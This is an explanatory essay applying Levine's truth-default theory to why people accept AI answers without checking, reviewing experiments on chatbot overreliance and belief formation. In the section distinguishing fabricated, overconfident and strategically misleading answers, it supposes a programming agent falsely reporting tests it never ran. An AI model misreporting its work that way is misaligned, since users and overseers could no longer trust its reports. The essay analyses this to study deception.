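# Why people believe AI systems by default, and what makes them suspicious

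## What does truth-default theory say, and can it apply to machines?

Truth-default theory is an account of why people believe one another and how they discover lies. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, set it out in a 2014 article in the *Journal of Language and Social Psychology* and later in a book, *Duped*. Its central idea is that people assume others are being honest unless something prompts doubt, usually without considering the question. Levine based the theory on studies of people lying to other people. Chatbots and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems also tell people things, some of them false, but it is not obvious how much of a theory about liars applies to software.

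*AI Ethics the Shaky Future of Truth*, an article from Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, describes a man who submitted an appeal he had worked on with an AI assistant. Only afterwards did he do a little more research, and he found that several transactions the assistant had supplied had never taken place. The same research would presumably have revealed this before he filed, but on Levine's theory he had no reason to do it then.

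### Default and bias

Levine's terms *truth-default* and *truth-bias* are easy to confuse. The truth-default is a passive presumption that a message is honest. A person may hold it because deceit never came to mind, or because she considered the possibility, looked for evidence, and did not find enough. Truth-bias is the measured share of messages that people judge honest, whether or not the messages are honest. Levine reports in *Deception and Deception Detection*, a summary of his research, that this share was above one half in all of his own studies.

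Laboratory experiments show why the truth-default and truth-bias need separate names. Participants typically hear a series of true and false statements and judge which are which. The instructions make them think about deceit, so they are no longer in the truth-default, but they still lean towards belief. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023), a study of Dutch fraud victims, cites a meta-analysis of 206 such studies with 24,483 judges. The judges correctly classified 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies, which means they believed the other 53% of the lies. If truths and lies came in equal numbers, the judges believed 57% of all statements, and this percentage is the truth-bias. Their overall accuracy was 54%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

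In Levine's first deception experiment, as a graduate student, he and Steven McCornack made some participants highly suspicious, and even those participants believed more often than they doubted. Levine recalls in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that he first attributed truth-bias to flawed or lazy thinking and planned to call his theory "Truth Bias Theory". He later decided that the tendency was useful and usually led people to correct conclusions, and he accepted a colleague's suggestion to replace "bias" with "default". Other deception researchers agree that people tend to believe others but dispute that they do so automatically. They see the tendency as an informed guess, based on the experience that most people are honest.

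### Triggers

A *trigger* is anything that prompts suspicion, or that moves a message already under suspicion to being judged deceptive. Levine's 2014 article names five. A homeowner whose roofer tells her that she needs a new roof could meet all of them:

- She thinks he has a reason to mislead her, since a new roof pays better than a repair. Levine calls this a *projected motive*, because the listener attributes it to the speaker.
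- He comes across as shifty. This is a dishonest *demeanour*.
- His account lacks *coherence*: the roof is past saving, and ten minutes later a patch would hold for years.
- His account lacks *correspondence* with something she knows. He puts the roof's age at thirty years, and she has the invoice from twelve years ago.
- A third party, say a neighbour, warns her about him.

Levine does not treat the list as complete. In a 2017 article he gave a shorter list that left out coherence, and added that whatever form the trigger takes, "something must happen to make people wonder". The defence lawyer Targow (2020) quoted that passage to the Supreme Court of California in *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief*, filed in a murder appeal, to argue that jurors who had not heard the defence's opening statement had no context in which to doubt a prosecution witness.

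A trigger for suspicion need not be good evidence of deception, and demeanour is the clearest example. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, describes demeanour as a cluster of behaviours that occur together and that people perceive together, such as an air of confidence or friendliness. Many people's demeanour does not match what they think or feel. An honest autistic person may seem deceptive to others, and a confident, friendly extrovert with a detailed story may be lying. Demeanour can therefore trigger or prevent suspicion while indicating little about whether a statement is true. Levine advises interviewers to ignore it and compare what a person says with what they can find out about the situation.

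### Two thresholds

Triggers vary in strength, and under the theory one trigger, or several together, must cross a threshold to cause suspicion. Suspicion here means suspended belief. The homeowner considers that the roofer may be deceiving her but has not concluded that he is. She goes over what he said, searches her memory, and perhaps looks for evidence. To judge him deceptive, she needs enough evidence to cross a second, higher threshold.

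The same kinds of information can trigger suspicion or settle the matter. The neighbour's warning might make her suspicious and the old invoice might settle the matter, or the other way round. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, summarise this part of the theory in similar terms and add that the trigger may arrive long after the lie.

Between the thresholds, several things can happen. The homeowner may ask a second roofer, who shows her that the photographs in the first report are of somebody else's roof, and she concludes that the first roofer lied. The second roofer may instead confirm the diagnosis, and she actively decides that the first was honest. Or she may make a phone call that nobody answers, find nothing either way, and then stay uneasy or drift back to believing the first roofer. This drift is why Levine's definition of the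 truth-default includes a fallback state as well as a starting state. As a result, a weak check that turns up nothing can lead a person back to believing a false statement.

Later versions of the theory do not all number its propositions the same way, so content is a more reliable guide than number when tracing a claim through the literature. Levine's web summary has 12 propositions, while Sánchez and colleagues list 14, which they credit to both the 2014 article and the later book.

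### Why believe by default?

Levine gives two reasons for thinking that people are better off with the default. The more important one is that communication could not work without it. In *When to believe lies*, Levine asks readers to imagine a world in which nobody could presume honesty. Everyone would have to assess every piece of information, and people would lose most of what they gain from talking to each other, such as learning from others' experience and coordinating on a task.

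His other reason is that the presumption is usually correct. Most people are honest most of the time, and a small number of prolific liars tell most of the lies. Ordinary people lie when the truth will not get them what they want, which is uncommon. Someone who believes everything such people say will nearly always be right and will save herself a great deal of trouble, but she will be easy to deceive on the rare occasions when somebody tries.

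The two reasons don't apply equally well to other settings. It is close to a general truth about language that communication needs some presumption of honesty, but whether that presumption is usually correct is an empirical question about how often people lie, and it could fail where false statements are common. Levine and Hee Sun Park have a simple probability model of how the accuracy of judgments changes with the proportion of lies.

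### How lies come to light

People rarely doubt what they are told, and they do little better than chance at detecting lies when experimenters tell them to try. In *How people really detect lies* (2002), Park, Levine and three colleagues studied how people catch liars in everyday life. They objected that judges in the usual experiment have only the speaker's behaviour to go on. The judges do not know the speaker, cannot ask questions or check facts, and must decide on the spot. So the researchers asked college students to recall a lie they had detected in their own lives, and to describe in their own words how they had found out and how long it had taken.

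The students had mostly learned of the lie from sources other than the liar's manner. Junger and colleagues report that third parties accounted for 32% of the discoveries, physical evidence for 18% and unsolicited confessions for 8%, with combinations of methods making up part of the rest. The students detected only 14.9% of the lies at the time of telling. Detection took more than an hour for 80.9% of the lies, more than a day for 60.3% and more than a week for 39.7%.

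This survey relied on students' memories of lies they had eventually discovered, so it cannot show how many lies they never noticed. It also asked what had finally revealed the lie. As Sánchez and colleagues point out, someone who had studied the liar's face for weeks and learned nothing from it might leave that out of the answer. Their own study tried to record events sooner after they happened. Over ten weeks, participants filled in an online form each time they felt they had detected a lie, and listed everything they had tried. Many of the lies came to light without the person having suspected anything, often through outside information. People who did suspect something looked for behavioural signs as well as outside information, and found the outside information more useful.

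Most replications of the 2002 survey have supported its findings. A meta-analysis of four studies, which Sánchez and colleagues cite, found that 82% of the indicators people reported came from sources other than the liar's behaviour, and 17% came from that behaviour.

By contrast, *Do people detect deception the way they think they do* (Sánchez and Masip, 2020) found that people mentioned behaviour more than outside information even when recalling lies they had detected. The study asked 70 students first how they believed lies could be detected, and then how they had actually detected them. The 26 who described one specific lie gave an average of 4.81 behavioural signs and 0.31 pieces of outside information for their beliefs, compared with 3.08 and 1.81 for the real lie. The exact balance is therefore uncertain, and may depend on who is asked and how. It is better supported that outside evidence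 matters far more in people's actual experience of lies than in their general beliefs about lying, since this held even in this study.

The man with the appeal fits the usual pattern. He found out from outside evidence, after he had already acted on what he believed.

### Lies, errors and something in between

The definition of deception complicates this comparison. In Levine's 2014 article, deception means intentionally, knowingly or purposely misleading another person. A lie is a narrower category, an outright falsehood that the teller knows is false. Communication without deceptive intent, awareness or purpose counts as honest, even if it is inaccurate. For example, a friend who gives you the wrong train time in good faith is being honest.

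Many false statements from AI systems look more like the train time than a lie. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, builds its text piece by piece, computing at each step what is likely to come next given the text so far and the patterns in its training data. It follows the same procedure whether the result is true or false, so an invented reference can read as fluently as a real one. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an essay in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, adds that false statements can also come from faults in the material the model draws on, and gives the example of a Google AI product that presented an April Fool's joke as fact.

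Not every misleading answer is of this kind, though, and it helps to keep three cases apart.

A *fabricated* answer refers to something that does not exist, such as a journal article, a court case or a transaction. The answer looks like a real reference, but the model can produce it without any aim to mislead. Checking it is simple in principle, because it only requires finding out whether the thing exists.

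An *overconfident* answer presents a claim as settled when the model has weak grounds for it. The claim may be true, but the certainty is still misleading, and looking up that one claim will not necessarily reveal the problem. To detect it, someone would have to collect many of the system's answers and compare how sure they sounded with how often they were right.

An answer is *strategically misleading* if the system gives it because misleading the user serves an objective the system is pursuing. For example, a programming agent trained to get its work accepted might report that it ran tests it never ran. This comes close to Levine's definition of deception, but whether it meets the definition depends on what counts as a purpose. The agent has deceived its user if it is enough that the false report serves the objective and that the agent would not make the report if it stopped serving the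 objective. If a purpose requires a mind, it is much less clear whether the agent has deceived its user.

The user usually cannot tell which of these she is looking at. The false report about the tests could equally be a fabrication, a sentence of the kind that commonly follows finished code. To tell the cases apart, she needs evidence from outside the message, such as evidence that the system had access to the correct information, or that its reports become more accurate when it has nothing to gain from a false one.

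### What carries over

Levine claims that people mostly tell the truth, that they lie when the truth will not serve them, and that a few of them do most of the lying. These claims assume intent, because they are about people who know the facts and decide whether to share them. They give no reason to expect a language model to be accurate. Someone has to measure how often a particular system is wrong on a particular sort of question. Levine's second argument for the default therefore has to be made separately for each use, because a person who believes a chatbot as readily as she believes her colleagues may be well served or badly misled.

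Levine's claims about listeners assume much less about the source. The default is mainly that the possibility of deception doesn't occur to the listener, and this can happen whether the source is a liar, a forgetful friend or a program. But believing what a person tells you means presuming both that she is sincere and that she knows what she is talking about, and Levine's theory is about sincerity. With a chatbot, much of the risk comes from presuming that it knows. A user could ask herself whether the chatbot is trying to deceive her, sensibly decide that it has no reason to, and never ask whether it is right.

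Most of the triggers also apply to machines. Honest mistakes, like lies, can involve contradictions or conflict with known facts, and a warning can be about a source's reliability rather than its honesty. For a system that communicates in text, demeanour has to mean the overall impression given by its fluency, tone, length and expressed confidence. Only the projected motive refers to intent, and even that trigger depends on what the listener believes, since she can suspect a system, or the company that sells it, of wanting to mislead her whether or not she is correct.

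The ways people discover lies also carry over to machines unevenly. Outside evidence exposes errors as well as it exposes lies. Confession carries over less well, because a liar who confesses is reporting something she knew all along. When a user asks a chatbot whether its answer was correct and it apologises, the same procedure produces both the apology and the original answer. The apology may be right, but a chatbot can also apologise for a correct answer. If the system had the correct information and misled the user anyway, the user could learn something from an admission, though she would still want to check it.

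In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) himself extends the theory to AI. The essay begins with students who used references that an AI system had made up. He argues that most information is accurate enough, that fact-checking is the best way to assess it when it is not, and that people do not consider whether something is true unless a trigger makes them, which leaves them open to misinformation. The original theory holds that people presume honesty and that most people are in fact honest. This version concerns the accuracy of information, regardless of anyone's intent, so it can cover the students' references. It also depends on a different factual premise, which surveys of how often people lie cannot support because they do not measure how often AI systems are wrong.

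The essay also describes a recent series of experiments in which AI judged whether human speakers were being deceptive. The students' situation is the reverse, with humans judging what an AI says. To find out whether people believe an AI system by default, experiments would need to show them its claims, some of them false, and record whether they check them.

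## Do people accept what AI systems tell them without checking?

People usually accept what AI systems tell them without checking in the experiments that come closest to testing this. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants reasoning problems and a chatbot secretly set to answer some of them correctly and others incorrectly. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73% of the time.

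Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in all, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They took their problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have an appealing wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

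Each participant answered seven such problems. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, was built into the survey page, and people could ask it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer or the appealing wrong one, each with a short explanation.

Levine (2021) writes in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that people in the truth-default are right about honest messages and fooled by lies, so their accuracy depends on the message rather than on their skill. If people believe a chatbot in the same way, truth-default theory predicts that their accuracy should rise and fall with the chatbot's.

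### The three experiments

In Study 1, with 359 participants in a university laboratory, people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the problems correctly. People with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Those two figures include the problems on which people never opened the chat, nearly half of the total. When they did open it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

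The 79.8% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones that tempt people anyway, so some participants would have given the same answers without it. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence because it comes from comparing people who had a faulty chatbot with people who had none.

People with access to the chatbot were also more confident because of it, although about half of its answers were wrong. They rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, 11.7 points higher than the group without access. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident than people who received fewer.

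A lack of time to check does not seem to explain why people accept a chatbot's wrong answers. In Study 2, 485 participants had either 30 seconds per problem or as long as they wanted. Everyone had the chatbot, except on one randomly placed problem that served as a baseline. The deadline made people less accurate, but it did not make them rely on the chatbot more. With a deadline, they opened it on 49.9% of the problems and followed 72.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 53.9% and 74.6% without one.

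The deadline had a larger effect on people who rejected the chatbot's answer. In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and then solved the problem in 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points less often than people without a deadline. They were more likely to reject the chatbot's wrong answer and then give a wrong answer of their own.

Study 3 tested whether payment and feedback would help people do better. About half of its 450 online participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out after each problem whether they had got it right. This group overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so greater wariness of the chatbot alone does not explain the difference.

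It is hard to know why this worked, because the researchers introduced the pay and the feedback together. Pay gives people a reason to try harder. Feedback shows participants who copied a wrong answer that the chatbot makes mistakes, and on Levine's theory, learning this from an outside source can trigger suspicion. The paid group also did far better on the problem without a chatbot, at 64.2% against 42.4%, so some of the extra overrides probably came from more careful arithmetic rather than suspicion. Even this group got only 45.5% right when the chatbot was wrong, well below the 64.2% they got right without it.

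The table shows the percentage of correct answers in Studies 2 and 3. The first column covers all participants on the one problem where they had no chatbot. The other columns cover only participants who opened the chat on at least two problems.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no deadline | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
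| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

People who chose to open the chat may differ from those who didn't, so the first column is only a rough comparison. The gap between the other two columns is more reliable, because the chatbot was right or wrong at random. Pay and feedback narrowed that gap from about 50 points to about 44.

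### What the experiments leave open

A chatbot that is wrong half the time is unusual. Wrong answers to such simple problems should be much rarer in ordinary use, so the figures do not estimate how much harm chatbots do there. But the frequent errors also gave participants more chances to become suspicious than most users get, so acceptance could be higher outside the laboratory.

Participants also chose which problems to ask the chatbot about. People who asked may have been stuck, or may already have trusted chatbots, and either would make them more likely to accept the answer. The rates at which participants followed the chatbot may therefore not hold for people who see an AI answer they didn't ask for.

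Shaw and Nave also told their online participants not to use outside aids, which ruled out the most useful kind of check, since people usually discover lies through outside evidence. These participants could check the chatbot only by working through the problem themselves. That is easy enough for a puzzle like the bat and ball, so a person who adopted the wrong answer either did not do the sum or did it badly. This is little evidence of whether the same person would have looked up a doubtful date or court case.

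People may doubt an AI's answer and still adopt it. One participant may have copied the chatbot's answer without considering that it might be wrong. Another may have found it odd, read the explanation and been convinced. A third may have stayed unsure but copied it because she had no better answer. Shaw and Nave call all three "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny, but their data show only what people typed, not how much they scrutinized the answer first.

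### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro measured how often people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave had not done. Their July 2026 paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, reported five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian animated film *Momo*. They chose details that people seldom write about online, and the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got the questions wrong almost every time. Participants could always write that they didn't know or leave the answer blank.

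The five experiments include eight comparisons between people with and without access to the model's answers. People without access declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, compared with between 1% and 8% for people with access. The result held whether people had to request the answer or saw it automatically, which removes one of the doubts about Shaw and Nave's experiments.

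People with access to the AI answers attempted more questions but got fewer right. When no money was at stake, they answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without access. So some people must have given a wrong AI answer to a question they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 75.9 out of 100 with access and 29.6 without.

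When there is no penalty for a wrong answer, someone who knows nothing about the turtle may reasonably think that the chatbot's guess is better than a blank. In three of the experiments, however, the researchers also paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, while participants who declined to answer neither gained nor lost money. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) cents on average, which is above zero only if *p* is more than one half. A participant who cared about the money should therefore have copied the AI answer only if she thought it more likely right than wrong.

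Most participants still answered. In one of these three experiments, paid participants with access to AI advice declined 8% of the questions and got 16% right, which implies that they lost about 6 cents per question. Those without access declined 41% and got 27% right, which implies a loss of about half a cent. Paying people led them to ask for AI advice less often, and those with access got more questions right when they were paid. These participants received no feedback, so their improvement suggests that pay alone can reduce overreliance a little. The sums were small, and larger ones might do more.

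Marcoccia and colleagues' study with film questions had no condition in which the AI was usually right, so they could not test whether people would be as reluctant to write "I don't know" when the advice was good. They also did not record whether people looked for the answer elsewhere. They counted a tentative reply such as "green?" as an answer, so some of the people who stopped writing "I don't know" may still have had doubts.

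Neither team compared the chatbot with a human adviser. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people usually give advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way from their own opinion towards the adviser's. Their participants seemed to give it too much. But people in advice studies often start with an opinion, and many of these participants had none, so the difference may come from the task as much as from the source. Another explanation, from Shaw in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), is that human experts show uncertainty and admit when a subject is outside their field, while chatbots rarely do. To test this, researchers would have to give people identically worded wrong answers from a chatbot and from a person.

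### What users do in ordinary conversations

People who use a chatbot for their own work have more at stake than laboratory participants, and they can look things up. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) gives some idea of how often they question what the chatbot tells them. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sampled 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 and used its own models to sort them by what the user did. In 15.8% of the conversations the user questioned reasoning that didn't hold up, in 20.3% they noticed that Claude might be missing context, and in 8.7% they checked a fact or claim that mattered.

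The percentages count conversations, not claims, so they don't show that people leave more than nine in ten of Claude's claims unchecked. Many conversations, such as a request to make an email friendlier, contain nothing worth checking, and nobody knows how many contained an error. Most importantly, the models had access only to what users typed to Claude, so they would miss a user who opened a search engine or already knew the subject. The true rate of checking is therefore higher than 8.7%, possibly much higher.

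The sample may also lean towards careful users. Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, which excludes anyone who asks one question, reads the answer and leaves without questioning it in the chat. Anthropic also believes the people in the sample were probably early adopters who are comfortable with AI.

Comparisons within the sample are more informative than the percentages themselves. Users checked facts in 5.5% of the conversations in which Claude produced something like a document, a program or an interactive tool, and in 9.2% of the others. In the first group, they also questioned Claude's reasoning less often (13% against 16.2%), even though they had given it more detailed instructions at the start. People may doubt work less when it looks finished, or they may check it outside the chat, by running a program or showing a draft to a colleague. Anthropic mentions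 both explanations but cannot tell from its data which is right.

Better field evidence would come from tracking what users do outside the conversation. For example, some AI search tools link their summaries to sources, and researchers can use browsing records to measure how often people open those links. However, a person may open a source out of interest in the subject rather than to check the summary.

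### Asking people whether they believe it

Asking people which of a chatbot's answers are true would be simpler, but the question itself gives them a reason to wonder. Levine demonstrates this on his own readers in *When to believe lies*. He tells them that most of them will not have wondered whether he really wrote his book until they reached that sentence. After reading it, they have at least considered that he might not have.

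David Clare and Levine measured how much asking people whether another person is honest makes them think about honesty. Participants watched recorded interviews and wrote down their thoughts either before or after answering that question about the speaker. Clare (2014) reports in *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment* that those who wrote first mentioned honesty or deception for 4.23% of the messages, compared with 23.93% for those who answered the question first. When participants instead interviewed someone face to face, the figures were under 1% and 8.46%. Clare and Levine published this line of research in 2019 as *Documenting the Truth-Default*.

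These experiments support the claim that people seldom consider whether someone is being honest unless prompted, and they show how easily a researcher can prompt them. If the same holds for AI output, studies in which people rate a chatbot's claims as true or false will overstate how sceptical people are in normal use.

Asking people afterwards whether they had doubts does not solve the problem. In his own experiment, Clare showed 186 students a job interview of about ten minutes. Among students who were not told to look for deception, those who listed their thoughts before anything else mentioned honesty 0.42 times on average. Yet students who were not told to look for deception averaged 5.26 out of 7 on a questionnaire about whether they had considered the speaker's honesty. The questionnaire may have prompted them to remember doubts they never had. The students who listed their thoughts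 may also have had passing doubts they didn't write down, in which case counting thoughts makes people look more trusting than they are.

Clare expected students to think about honesty more when the interview mattered to them. He told some that the applicant wanted a job as a research assistant, and others that she was applying to an undergraduate advisory board whose decisions could affect them. The second group cared more about the outcome but thought about honesty roughly as rarely as the first. Having something at stake may make people pay more attention without making them ask whether a message is true.

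The content of a message can sometimes make people suspicious, although the stakes did not. Levine, Punyanunt-Carter and Moore showed people one of six online videos, which included lectures, political speeches, a news investigation and an absurd parody of one. They searched the thoughts that people listed for words about deception. They found little disbelief except in response to the parody, and some of the parody's viewers expressed none.

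Nobody appears to have published a version of these experiments in which people read a chatbot's answers and list their thoughts. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* reports a similar test with an AI model as the judge, in which GPT-4 did not raise the possibility of deception unless it was asked for a judgment. In a version with people reading a chatbot's answers, the coders would also have to count thoughts about accuracy. Clare's coders looked for thoughts about whether a speaker was lying or telling the truth, and someone who wonders whether a chatbot has its dates right is not thinking about either.

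Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence comes from studies that record what people do with an answer without asking whether they believe it. Shaw and Nave's participants had to solve a puzzle, and Marcoccia and colleagues' had to name a colour or an animal. But even asking people to rate their confidence may change how they answer. In the first experiment where Marcoccia and colleagues did this after every question, people without AI access declined only 17% of the questions when no money was at stake, compared with 36% and 44% in the two earlier experiments. The researchers suspected that the rating had encouraged guessing and left it out of the next experiment.

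### Distrusting AI and relying on it

These results seem to conflict with the distrust of AI that many people report, and with experiments in which people were reluctant to use it. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people often stop using an algorithm after they see it make a mistake, a reaction researchers call *algorithm aversion*. Other experiments have found the opposite, *algorithm appreciation*. Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. Shaw and Nave cite both findings and note that the preference for algorithms appears in structured tasks.

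Algorithm aversion can coexist with high reliance because people have to see an algorithm's mistakes to be put off by them. Participants in Study 1 received wrong answers about half the time, but nobody told them so, and those who received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. In Study 3, the people who overrode the chatbot more often were the ones who saw which of their answers were wrong.

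Distrust can also keep people from using a chatbot. In Study 2, 170 of the 485 participants opened the chat once or never, and they scored lower than the others on a measure of trust in AI. Their accuracy did not depend reliably on whether the chatbot was set to be right. A population could therefore contain many people who distrust AI and avoid it, and many others who consult it and accept most of what it says. Surveys would pick up the first group's distrust, while experiments on following AI advice would mostly measure the second group.

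This cannot be the whole explanation, because trust also mattered among people who used the chatbot. In Study 1, a participant whose trust was one standard deviation above the average had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer as a participant with average trust. People's stated views of AI in general therefore give some indication of what they will do with a particular answer. But Bertram, Lalot and colleagues (2025), in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, reported no evidence of a link between trust and judgments of truth, which suggests that distrust need not make people more sceptical of the statements they are judging.

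Truth-default theory offers a reason for this. A survey question about trusting AI makes people think about its reliability, and they may sincerely answer that it is poor. When the same person asks a chatbot an hour later how long to boil an egg, nothing reminds her of her survey answer. Similarly, if readers rate an article lower because it is labeled as AI-written, the label and the request for a rating have both drawn their attention to its source. Their ratings show how people judge AI content when they are thinking about its source, which they may not be doing in everyday use.

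People can also accept an answer without checking it even when they do not much trust the source and are aware that it could be wrong. A person who believes that a chatbot is wrong a third of the time may still take its answer about a film she has never seen, because her own guess would be worse and looking it up would take longer than the answer is worth.

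## Is this acceptance automatic, or an informed guess about the source?

Psychologists disagree about why people believe so much of what others tell them, and their explanations lead to different expectations about AI. In the Spinozan account, people cannot understand a claim without believing it, at least briefly. In the adaptive lie detector account, people have no fixed tendency to believe or disbelieve, and when they have little evidence about a claim, they guess from what they know of the situation. In the epistemic vigilance account, people routinely check, with little effort, whether a claim is plausible and its source reliable. So a person who copies a chatbot's wrong answer may have believed it automatically, guessed that chatbots are usually right, or checked it quickly and found nothing wrong.

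Levine's theory is closest to the Spinozan account because belief comes first in both. But his truth-default is only a passive presumption, and he does not claim that people must believe whatever they understand.

### Believing in order to understand

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, took this idea from the philosopher Spinoza and contrasted it with one from Descartes. Descartes thought a person can understand an idea before judging it true or false. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea includes accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. The paper compares the mind to a library. A Cartesian librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on nonfiction, so an untagged book is one nobody has read yet. A Spinozan librarian tags only the fiction, which saves work but makes a new novel look like nonfiction until somebody reads it.

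The two systems give the same results unless something interrupts the librarian, so the researchers interrupted people. Thirty-five students read statements that supposedly defined Hopi words, such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The words were nonsense, so the students could not rely on prior knowledge. After most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared. Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. At the end, the computer asked questions such as whether a twyrin was a doctor.

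The interruption did not harm memory for true statements. Students correctly identified 55% of them without the tone and 58% with it. For false statements, correct identifications fell from 55% without the tone to 35% with it. Students mistook 21% of uninterrupted false statements for true ones, compared with 33% of interrupted false statements, though this increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

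The tone may instead have made students unsure, and unsure people may tend to answer "true". Gilbert and his colleagues gave two reasons to doubt this. First, students mistook 8% of the statements they had never seen for false ones, and only 3% for true ones. Second, guessing might have slowed students down, but they answered no more slowly when they mistook an interrupted false statement for a true one. Neither reason is conclusive, because people may guess differently about a statement they half remember than about one they have never seen, and they can guess quickly.

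A second experiment tested whether a warning helps. Women watched video clips of smiling men and learned, either just before or just after each clip, whether the man's happiness was real or faked. Interruption again made them mistake false smiles for genuine ones, and it made no difference whether the warning came first. The researchers concluded that people may be unable to choose to start from disbelief. But only 18 women provided usable data, and each saw just one interrupted false smile with the warning before it and one with the warning after.

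A later study by Gilbert's group is harder to explain as guessing. In the study, described in Levy and Mandelbaum's *The Powers that Bind*, participants read reports of two crimes, with the false details printed in red, and then recommended prison terms. Half also had to watch a stream of digits for the number 5. Undistracted participants recommended six years when the false details made the crime look milder and seven when they made it look worse. Distracted participants recommended five and eleven years, respectively. Choosing a prison term does not involve answering "true" or "false", so a habit of answering "true" cannot explain the difference. However, distracted participants may have failed to notice that some of the text was red and reasonably assumed that a crime report was accurate.

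The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum defends the strongest version of the theory in *Thinking is Believing* (2014), arguing that the structure of the mind makes it impossible to consider a proposition without believing it. Part of his evidence comes from experiments in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fakes and received invented scores. In one experiment, the researchers told participants beforehand that the scores would be bogus, but the participants still judged their own ability by them. Someone who reads a notice that a chatbot makes mistakes and then reads its answers is in a similar situation. Pantazi and colleagues cite several other studies in which people used information after learning that it was false. However, a score of 24 out of 25 might make a person feel more capable even if she doesn't believe she earned it.

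### Guessing from context

Street (2015), in *ALIED* (Adaptive Lie Detector), proposes that people judge a statement using good evidence about it, such as a confession, when they have it. Otherwise, they rely on what they know about statements of that sort, for example that most people tell the truth or that salespeople often lie. A liar's behaviour usually reveals little and most people are honest, so the sensible guess is usually to believe the statement. Police officers expect suspects to lie and tend to judge their statements to be lies.

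Truth-default theory could also explain the officers' judgments by treating their experience of suspects as a trigger. Street objects that this makes the theory hard to test, because anything that leads someone to judge a statement a lie can count as a trigger. His own account makes a testable prediction. People who expect mostly lies and have little other evidence should become more accurate as lies become more common, whereas people who start from belief should become less accurate.

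Street admits that his account does not explain how people choose among several pieces of evidence. In a 2013 experiment he cites, people who knew what incentive each speaker had to lie could almost always tell whether the speaker was lying. When they could also see how the speaker behaved, their accuracy fell to just under 80%, so they had let behavior, a weak cue, interfere with a nearly perfect one. Chatbot users might likewise know how often a chatbot is wrong and still be swayed by how well it writes.

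Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, applied the idea to Gilbert's results and called it the "informed Cartesian" account. They argued that interruption leaves people undecided. If people then have to answer "true" or "false", they guess from the context, and the guess looks like automatic belief. To test this, they showed students silent eight-second clips of people speaking and told them after each clip whether the speaker had lied. A tone interrupted some trials. Later the students had to recall who had lied, but only half could also answer "unsure".

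Students who could not answer "unsure" answered "truth" for 56% of the interrupted clips and 47% of the others. For students who could, the figures were 51% and 48% with "unsure" answers excluded, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In an earlier study, Street and Daniel Richardson had asked people to give a running judgment while they watched a speaker. People leaned towards belief in the first moments, but that leaning also disappeared when they could say they were unsure.

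A defender of Spinoza can reply that people who press "unsure" may still believe the claim unconsciously. Street and Kingstone answer that Gilbert's evidence also consists of people's explicit answers, so this objection would undermine his evidence too. The result is less of a problem for Levine, because the task had already taken the students out of the truth-default. Even if people are undecided when asked for a judgment, they could still presume honesty the rest of the time.

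Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder also suspected that guessing had distorted the earlier results, as the Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* explains. They ran similar experiments and used a statistical model to estimate separately how often people remembered a verdict and how often they guessed it. Their results for the invented Hopi words looked like Gilbert's when they scored them roughly as he had. After they corrected for guessing, they found that distraction had impaired memory for "true" verdicts but not for "false" ones, the opposite of what the Spinozan account predicts. With trivia statements, distraction impaired memory for both.

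### Checking as a matter of routine

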